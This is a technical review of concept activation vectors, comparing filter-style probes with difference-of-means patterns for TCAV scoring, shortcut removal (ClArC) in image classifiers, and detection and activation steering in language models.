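FunnyBirds provides the opposite test, because an accurate network has to use the part that defines each class. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues averaged the score's distance from 0.5 over the ten classes. The best possible average distance is 0.5, which requires all the images within each class to have sensitivities of the same sign.

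In the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-CAVs reached 0.5 and the filter-CAVs did not, although most of these filters classified unseen images well. The usual significance test didn't reveal the problem either. Pahde and colleagues refitted each CAV 500 times on random subsets and found that nearly all the scores differed significantly from 0.5, for filters as well as patterns. The test can only show that a score reliably differs from 0.5, not that it is as high as it should be or even on the correct side of 0.5.

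In ResNet18, all the CAVs reached the maximum. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the way sensitivity spreads over the whole image in this network, so that noise in irrelevant regions matters less. There may be a simpler reason. After its last block, ResNet18 only averages each channel over the 7-by-7 grid of positions and applies one linear layer. The output for class k is therefore

$$h_k(a) = b_k + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{c}\sum_{r} W_{kc}\,a_{cr}$$

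where c runs over the channels, r over the positions, and W contains the weights of the linear layer. The gradient is $W_{kc}/49$ at every position and for every image. If the activations come from the output of the last block, each CAV has the same sensitivity for every image, and its TCAV score is 0 or 1. Even a random vector would then get a perfect result.

Pahde and colleagues' maps for ResNet18 fit this explanation, because the sensitivity is positive at all 49 positions, whichever vector they used. ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100, which also end in averaging and a linear layer, behaved the same way. EfficientNet-B0 ends in these steps too, but the filters' scores varied between images, which is only possible if the activations came from before a final non-linear step. The result for ResNet18 probably doesn't show which vector is better.

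The distance from 0.5 also hides whether a score is above or below 0.5. If a filter gives a TCAV score of 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five, its average distance is the maximum of 0.5, even though the scores of 0 wrongly indicate that five of the defining parts count against their own classes. The filters may therefore have done worse than their results suggest.

The test also favours any vector that produces extreme scores, because it includes only concepts that matter. A bird's feet don't define any class in this version of FunnyBirds, so a CAV for a type of foot should have no consistent effect on the output. Adding such concepts would show whether a method can also identify irrelevant concepts in a trained network. Testing other layers would help too, because Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers.

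### Where a wrong sign comes from

The sensitivity S(x) is a sum over all the activations in the layer, and its individual terms show how a filter goes wrong. Pahde and colleagues multiplied each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV, without adding up the results, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image. This "concept-sensitivity map" shows which parts of the image contribute to the sensitivity and whether they raise or lower it.

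In the examples from VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern's maps were positive on the beak or wing that defined the class. The filters' maps were noisy, with positive and negative patches where the part was absent. For the wings in VGG16, negative patches outweighed positive ones, so the total sensitivity was negative, even though the network needs the wing to recognise the bird.

Many small errors can outweigh a clear signal. Suppose the wing covers 4 of 49 positions and contributes 0.5 at each, which gives 2. If each of the other 45 positions contributes −0.05, they add up to −2.25, and the total is −0.25. Someone looking at the map would still find the wing, because its values are ten times as large in magnitude as the rest. But the TCAV score uses only the sign of the total, so the effect counts as negative.

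Suppressor neurons could produce such a background, because their weights in a filter add to the map wherever the class output is sensitive to them. The maps are selected examples, but they agree with the scores. Analysts could also use such maps to check where a CAV's sensitivity comes from. If most of it comes from regions that don't contain the concept, they shouldn't trust the TCAV score.

### Removing a shortcut

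ClArC, the family of methods for unlearning shortcuts, starts from a trained network and a CAV for the unwanted feature. Anders and colleagues introduced two versions that change the activations directly. Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, gives every image the same amount of the feature. With a CAV v of length 1 and the average activations z of images without the feature, it replaces the activations a by

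$$a' = a - v\,(v\cdot a - v\cdot z)$$

The term in brackets measures how much more of the feature the image has than an average clean image, and the method subtracts that amount along v. Augmentative ClArC instead uses the average of images that have the feature, so that, for example, every image looks as if it had a timestamp. The network then has to be trained further, because it would otherwise assign all images to the class it associates with timestamps.

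Projection acts on every image, including those without the unwanted feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that this harms clean images unless the unwanted feature is roughly perpendicular to the useful ones. Projection also treats all classes alike, although a feature that is a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

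Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, by Dreyer and colleagues, is the version mentioned earlier that retrains the network with a penalty on the squared sensitivity:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\left(\nabla h(a)\cdot v\right)^2$$

Squaring penalizes positive and negative sensitivities equally. In the full version, h is a weighted sum of the class outputs. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts it from the correction. Dreyer and colleagues found that random weights of +1 and −1 improved training.

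The penalty is zero when the gradient is perpendicular to v, so an error in v changes what the network unlearns. If neuron 1 in the two-neuron layer responds to timestamps instead of stripes, the pattern, (1, 0), gives zero penalty only when the output doesn't depend on neuron 1, as intended. With the filter, (1, −2/3), a gradient of (2, 3) also gives zero penalty, as in the earlier example, even though a timestamp still raises the output by 2. A network that uses only neuron 2, with a gradient of (0, 1), ignores timestamps but is still penalized. The filter can therefore leave the shortcut in place and discourage the use of harmless features.

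### The timestamp in VGG16

Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to the network that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They tested the corrected network on clean images and on the same images with a timestamp added to each. They also measured how much of the prediction's relevance fell on the timestamp, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels. The last column shows how far the TCAV score was from 0.5 after the correction, computed along the reference direction for each image.

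| CAV | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, timestamp on every image | Relevance on the timestamp | TCAV distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Ridge | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Logistic | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Pattern | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Without correction, adding the timestamp lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points. The drop was 45 points after correction with the best filter and 11 after correction with the pattern. The standard errors are about 0.01, so chance can't explain the difference. Correction with the pattern didn't remove the shortcut completely, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 points.

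These results are better evidence for the pattern than its alignment scores, because accuracy on images with timestamps doesn't depend on a reference direction. The strength of the penalty is unlikely to explain the results, because Pahde and colleagues' preprint, which has the same figures for VGG16, lists a λ of 10 million for all five vectors. But equal values of λ mean equal penalties only if the vectors have the same length, since doubling v quadruples the penalty.

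The TCAV scores in the last column conflict with the other columns. The network corrected with the logistic vector was the least sensitive to timestamps by this score, yet its accuracy with timestamps was only 0.37. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a network gets a distance of zero if half the images have a large positive sensitivity and half have a large negative one. The drop in accuracy is the better measure of whether a correction worked.

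In the X-rays of children's hands, the shortcut is raised brightness. Unlearning the SVM's direction in VGG16 raised accuracy on brightened images from 0.50 to 0.70, close to the pattern's 0.75. However, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.78 to 0.69, while the pattern left it at 0.78. Unlearning the SVM's direction apparently removed useful features along with brightness, as the example with the gradient (0, 1) suggests it could.

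### Smaller gains in other networks

The large advantage in VGG16 is an exception. The next table gives accuracy when every test image has the shortcut. It leaves out lasso and ridge, which never outperformed the better of the two filters shown.

| Network and shortcut | No correction | SVM | Logistic | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
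| ResNet50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The pattern outperforms the best filter by 32 points for the timestamp in VGG16, but by no more than 5 points in any row of this table. In the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the pattern and logistic regression perform equally well. There the choice between filters matters more than the choice between filter and pattern. With the brightness shortcut, lasso raised accuracy to only 0.39, while logistic regression raised it to 0.62. With the timestamp, correcting with the SVM's vector left the network worse than no correction.

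The tie for brightness in EfficientNet-B0 probably occurred because the corrected networks had almost no room to improve. Their accuracy was 0.75 on brightened images, close to the 0.77 they reached on clean ones.

Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks for three artifacts that occur naturally in the skin-lesion photographs: band-aids, rulers and marks drawn on the skin. To test the correction, they cut the artifacts out of some photographs and pasted them into others. Band-aids did little harm even before correction. Pasting one into every image lowered the accuracy of VGG16 from 0.83 to 0.75, and correction raised it to 0.78 with the SVM and 0.79 with the pattern. In EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer, no vector changed the accuracy. In VGG16, the relevance on the band-aid fell from 0.51 to 0.46 with the SVM and to 0.31 with the pattern, so the pattern changed what the network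 relied on, though this hardly affected its predictions.

In the preprint, Pahde and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.50 with the SVM and 0.61 with the pattern for brightness in EfficientNet-B0, whereas the published version has 0.75 for both. The uncorrected network has the same accuracy in both versions, so the difference seems to come from how they carried out the correction. In the preprint, SVM, logistic and ridge regression all ended up with the largest λ they tried. A stronger penalty might have helped these filters, so the pattern's lead in the preprint may be partly due to the limited range of λ.

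The preprint also reports that filters did better for brightness in ResNet18, where logistic regression reached 0.74 and the pattern 0.67. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the artifact's direction. For the timestamp in the same network, the pattern did best, with 0.73 compared with 0.60 for logistic regression. However, the pattern lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, while logistic regression lowered it only to 0.83. An analyst choosing a vector should therefore compare accuracy on both clean images and images with the artifact.

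### How CAV-based correction compares with other methods

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, compares P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three methods that don't use a CAV. The conditions are harder than in the trials by Pahde and colleagues because training images are scarce and nearly all of them follow the misleading correlation, as do the images available for choosing settings.

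Two of the other methods are standard ways of making classifiers robust. Both divide the images into groups by class and by whether the shortcut is present. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where it does worst. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from each group.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes the training images. A generative model alters each image slightly until the network changes its prediction. A human expert, or a second network in the expert's place, then judges whether the altered image shows the newly predicted class. If the alteration only made a watermark bolder, the image keeps its original label and is added to the training set so that the network learns to ignore the watermark.

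Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective of the five methods. Methods based on explanations, including the two versions of ClArC, generally did better than the other two. This ranking doesn't show which kind of CAV is better, and the leading method doesn't use a CAV at all. The study describes pattern-CAVs as generally preferable for ClArC because they are more reliable when activations are noisy, but it bases this preference on the experiments by Pahde and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for patterns.

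Whichever CAV they use, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, and at least one class that includes images both with and without it. People rarely have such labels in practice, so the study also tried labels from spectral relevance analysis, which groups images by similar relevance maps. This method had difficulty with complex features and very rare groups. Counterfactual knowledge distillation doesn't need these labels and can work even when every image in a class has the shortcut.

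Rare groups also made it hard to choose settings such as λ, because the apparent best setting may depend on a handful of validation images. This also affects comparisons between vectors, because a filter has a penalty strength to tune before the correction starts and a difference of means does not. Patterns therefore have a practical advantage when reliable validation data are scarce.

### Reading a concept and moving along it

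Detecting a concept requires a different vector from the trials above. In the two-neuron layer, the optimal filter separated striped from plain images better than the pattern did. The filter also suits sorting images by a concept, since both tasks involve reading the concept from the activations.

Pahde and colleagues name concept bottleneck models as another use for filters. These models base their predictions on concept scores, such as "red wing" or "yellow beak", so that people can see which concepts led to a prediction. The post-hoc version by Yuksekgonul and colleagues computes the scores by projecting a trained network's activations onto a set of CAVs, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the scores. Pahde and colleagues argue, without testing it in an experiment, that this classifier can compensate for errors in the CAVs' directions but depends on scores that separate the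 groups well.

The advantage of filters here depends on which concepts the model includes. In the two-neuron layer, the patterns for stripes and brightness are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which give the scores a₁ and a₁ + a₂. The final classifier can combine them:

$$\tfrac{5}{3}\,a_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,(a_1 + a_2) = a_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,a_2$$

This combination is the optimal filter for stripes, so the patterns lose no accuracy as long as brightness is one of the concepts. If it isn't, the classifier can't subtract brightness, and the filter does better. The combination can also mislead people who interpret the model by its weights. A zebra classifier that relies on stripes would give brightness a negative weight because brightness acts as a suppressor, as a neuron can, but the weight would make it look as if zebras were dark.

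Sensitivity tests and steps along a concept need the pattern because both are meant to show what happens when the concept appears. The gradient of a class output measures how much the output changes per unit of activation, so it needs to be multiplied by the change in activation that the concept causes, which the pattern describes. A filter's weight instead measures how much a unit of activation counts as evidence for the concept, so multiplying the gradient by it leaves out that change.

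Steps along the two vectors can raise the score equally while changing the activations differently. Adding stripes to an image changes the activations by (1, 0), which raises the score a₁ − (2/3)a₂ by 1. The shortest step that raises the score by 1 is (0.69, −0.46), which runs along the filter. It is 17% shorter, but part of the increase comes from lowering neuron 2, which adding stripes never does. The stripe detector gives the same score after either step, but after the filter step, a later layer that uses neuron 2 to measure brightness would respond as if the image had become darker.

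Some tasks involve both reading and moving. P-ClArC first measures how much of a feature an image has and then subtracts it, and it uses the same vector v for both steps. We could instead measure with a filter w and subtract along the pattern p:

$$a' = a - p\,(w\cdot a - w\cdot z)$$

where w is scaled so that w · p = 1. The table compares the three options in the two-neuron layer, with timestamps in place of stripes. The third column gives the length of the timestamp's shift that remains, compared with 1 before. The fourth gives the best AUC a linear classifier could still reach in detecting timestamps. The last is the average squared change to clean images, which should be small.

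| Measure with | Subtract along | Shift that remains | AUC that remains | Change to clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Filter | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Pattern | Pattern | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Filter | Pattern | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Using the filter for both steps changes clean images least, but it leaves more than half of the timestamp's effect. Using the pattern for both removes the whole effect but also erases everything else that neuron 1 registers. The combination also removes the whole effect, and it changes clean images only a little over half as much as the pattern does, because the filter less often responds to brightness as if it were a timestamp. Any filter w with w · p = 1 removes the whole shift, though a poorer one changes clean images more. The pattern p must be accurate, because an error in it leaves part of the timestamp behind.

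## The same choice in language models: difference of means or a trained probe

Researchers who study language models also choose between filters and patterns, but under other names. They call the classifier a linear probe and often fit it with logistic regression to texts with and without a concept. The usual alternative is the difference of means.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, typically a few thousand numbers long. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 lists, so the analyst has to choose a layer and a token. Many choose the last token because its activations can reflect the whole text, while an earlier token's activations depend only on the text up to that point.

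To detect a concept, the analyst projects the activations onto the vector, as with image models. To steer the model, the analyst adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text, for example to make its answers more truthful. Because steering moves the activations along the vector, the trials with image models suggest that a pattern should work better for steering.

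### Mass-mean probing

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of vector on simple true and false statements about things such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find where a model represents the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced the activations of one token in one layer at a time with those from the same statement about Toronto, which is true, and recorded how far the model's verdict moved towards "true". The activations that mattered were on the city's name, the last word of the statement, its full stop and the end of the prompt. They took their activations from the full stop.

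Their alternative to logistic regression, mass-mean probing, has two versions:

$$m_+ - m_- \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_w^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$$

The plain difference of means is a pattern, and correcting it for covariance gives the filter from linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark used the filter only to classify new statements from the dataset it was fitted on, because distractors may vary differently in another dataset. On other datasets they used the plain difference of means, which was about as accurate as logistic regression in the two larger models but less accurate in the smallest.

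They then tested whether the vectors could change how a model classified Spanish translations as true or false. They added the vector at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model classified the altered statements as confidently as real statements of the opposite kind. Each cell gives the false-to-true effect first, then the true-to-false effect.

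| Vector fitted on | 13B: logistic | 13B: difference of means | 70B: logistic | 70B: difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
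| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

Among the vectors fitted on true and false statements, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was wide in the 13B model but much narrower in the 70B model.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the steps. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same probe output as the average true statement's. If the logistic probe's direction is at an angle φ to the difference of means, its step is cos φ times as long as that difference, and the step's component along the difference is cos² φ times as long. At 60 degrees, these factors are a half and a quarter. The logistic vectors were therefore shorter and pointed in a different direction, and the results don't separate the two effects.

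A strong effect also doesn't prove that a vector represents truth. The last row of the table comes from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The difference of means from this text was a poor truth classifier, but it had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the effect. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26.

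### The worst-case argument

The research group EleutherAI offers a theoretical reason for using the difference of means. Suppose the model's behaviour depends on a linear score, β · a + α, that it computes from the activations. We don't know β, and our labels may not quite match the concept the model uses. We assume only that this score, used as a classifier, predicts our labels better than a constant would. The loss must be convex and must never rise when a score moves towards the correct label, which is true of the logistic and hinge losses. It follows that

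$$\beta\cdot(m_+ - m_-) > 0$$

To see why, suppose the average score with the concept were no higher than the average without it. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its group's average can't raise the expected loss. Moving both averages to the overall average can't raise it either, because the score with the concept rises or stays put, and the score without it falls or stays put. Every example now has the same score, so a constant predicts at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption.

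The difference of means is therefore the only direction along which a step raises the score for every β that satisfies the assumption. EleutherAI calls it worst-case optimal for this reason. In the two-neuron layer, the difference of means is (1, 0) and the optimal filter is (1, −2/3). If β is (1, 2), a step along the difference of means changes the score by 1, while a step along the filter changes it by 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

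The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. The effect may be tiny if β is nearly perpendicular to the difference of means. If we knew β, the best step of a given length would be along β itself. The argument also requires the model's behaviour to depend on a linear score related to our labels. A similar result from EleutherAI shows that neutralising the difference of means is both necessary and sufficient to remove everything a linear classifier could use to detect a binary concept. This fits the earlier calculation, where subtracting along the pattern brought the AUC down to 0.50.

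### Steps between the probe and the difference of means

Most comparisons test one probe against one difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that the two can detect a concept equally well but steer differently. Their own study covers the whole range in between, with the directions

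$$(\Sigma_w + \lambda I)^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$$

As λ grows, these directions move from near the optimal filter to the difference of means, as they do with ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the formula instead of training classifiers.

They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension, because activations differ in scale between models. τ is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A penalty setting of 10 would therefore be about 1,000τ in LLaMA, which gives a direction close to the difference of means (a pattern). In Gemma, the same setting would be only about 0.002τ, which gives a direction close to the other end (a filter).

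Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and positive sentiment as the two main concepts. They measured detection by the AUC on unseen answers and reviews, and steering by how much the model's preference shifted towards true answers or positive words. Stronger steering also disturbs the rest of the model's behaviour, so they compared the vectors at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This avoids the problem of unequal steps in Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

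In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best at a larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ, which is much closer to the difference of means. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best λ was larger for steering than for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

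How much the choice of vector matters for steering depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the vector that was best at detection had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a vector between them had 27–56% more effect than the difference of means. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted and steered on the same kind of text, that gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. It therefore probably reflects a mismatch between reviews and steering prompts more than a general advantage of intermediate vectors.

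The difference of means was a much poorer detector here than in Marks and Tegmark's work. A likely reason is that their statements follow fixed templates, which leave a filter little variation to cancel, whereas reviews and free-form answers vary in topic, length and style.

Sometimes the two vectors barely differ. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means by averaging the cosine similarity of their vectors over layers. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 and 0.80. The paper attributes the lowest value to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in Qwen, and suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. The overlap is a good reason to use logistic regression for detection, but it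 doesn't show that the resulting vector steers better.

### Carrying a vector to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also moved vectors from one model to another, which requires different rules for filters and patterns. They fitted a linear map on neutral text that predicts model B's activations from model A's:

$$a_B \approx M a_A + b$$

A steering vector v is a change in activations, so if M maps model A's activations to model B's, the vector becomes Mv in B. A probe converts activations into a score, so its weight vector has to be multiplied by the transpose of the map from B back to A. The earlier rule for rescaling a neuron is a special case.

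Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. Transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because an AUC close to 1 changes little even when separation worsens. On a measure without this ceiling, the probes still did better in 9 of 12 cases. Some of the steering loss may also come from errors in the maps.

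### When the difference of means steers the wrong way

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* in which the difference of means fails at steering. They asked the small model Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From an early layer onward, a logistic regression distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding the difference of means between them made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

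A vector built from the model's output weights did better. Galeone and colleagues took the weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the weights for confident ones. Adding this vector reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. They also built a refusal direction from words such as "cannot". The difference of means was almost perpendicular to this direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.06.

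The labels may explain the failure. They recorded whether the thing in the question existed, but the aim was to change whether the model refused to answer. Galeone and colleagues also suspect that their vector captured differences in how the questions were worded. The worst-case guarantee evidently didn't apply, so the refusals can't have depended on a linear score that satisfied the guarantee's assumption.

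In a third test, Sadeghi and Becker used labels closer to the behaviour and got a better result. They labelled trivia questions by whether any of the model's six answers was correct. The model had declined to answer most of the questions without a correct answer, so the difference of means largely separated declining from answering correctly. Adding it made the model decline 18–44 percentage points more of the questions it had previously answered inconsistently and wrongly. A random vector with the same side effect increased this by only 1–9 points. For this concept, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in LLaMA.

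### Directions the output ignores

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) investigated why probes steer badly. They tested 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using texts written by another language model. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe and computed a difference of means at five depths.

They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. The rate at which this probability rises along a vector v is the sensitivity from TCAV, with that probability as the output. Shafran and Geva write it as a product:

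$$S = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\operatorname{corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

Here Jv lists how fast each token's score (before conversion to a probability) changes along v, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its probability p. The product is small if the output hardly responds to v, if the context makes tokens that express the concept unlikely, or if v raises the scores of the wrong tokens.

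The output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions in activation space, about 1% of the dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors changed the output 26% more than probe vectors of the same length. A probe can use any dimension that helps it predict the label, including dimensions the rest of the model doesn't use.

To test this explanation, Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. A language model judged the steered texts for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. The restriction improved the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, often to about the level of the difference of means. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the part of the ordinary probes that lay outside those directions caused much of their poor steering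 and contributed only slightly to detection.

The best steering direction for a concept also changed between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. By the calculation used earlier for matched images, no single vector can then have an average similarity above about √0.2, or 0.45, with these directions. A difference of means can even suppress its concept in contexts where it is poorly aligned with the best direction.

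### Where language differs from images

In language models too, vectors near the filter detect a concept better, while vectors near the pattern usually steer better. Language-model studies usually judge a vector by its effect on the output, because text rarely allows the matched pairs from which Pahde and colleagues took their reference directions. For example, replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true, but it also changes the city. Testing the effect on the output needs no reference direction, but a vector for the wrong concept can score well, as the vector fitted on likely text did.

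Text also requires a choice of which tokens to use. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concepts with labels for individual tokens or image regions, mainly using linear classifiers as the concept vectors. Their models included Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the image model CLIP and a Qwen model for text. Many tokens labelled with a concept scored no higher than tokens without it. In one image dataset, only about 40% of the tokens with the concept scored above the 98th percentile of those without it, even in the best layer.

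Goldberg and colleagues detected emotions in text with the Llama model much more reliably when they used only the few highest-scoring tokens. This gave an F1 score of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the average over tokens and 0.21 for the last token. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. All three methods used the same type of vector, so the differences come from how the token scores were used.

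Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite for truthfulness and sentiment, where the last token worked better than the highest-scoring one. This may be partly because a few words can express joy, while whether a statement is true usually depends on the whole statement.

The choice of tokens also affects fitting. If an analyst labels whole texts and averages over all their tokens, many tokens labeled "joy" will have nothing to do with joy. Joyful texts also share topics, such as weddings and holidays, so the difference of means would include those topics too. If the tokens without joy were like tokens from any other text, they would only shorten the vector, as random label errors do.

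A few dimensions in a language model can have far larger activations than the rest, which can also distort the difference of means. Suppose a concept shifts the activations by a distance of 2, and one unrelated dimension has a standard deviation of 50. With 100 texts per group, the difference of means in that dimension has a standard error of about 7. An error of that size alone would turn the vector about 74 degrees away from the concept's direction. A filter would give the dimension very little weight because of its high variance. If the dimension's value is large but nearly constant, it cancels in the subtraction and harms neither vector.
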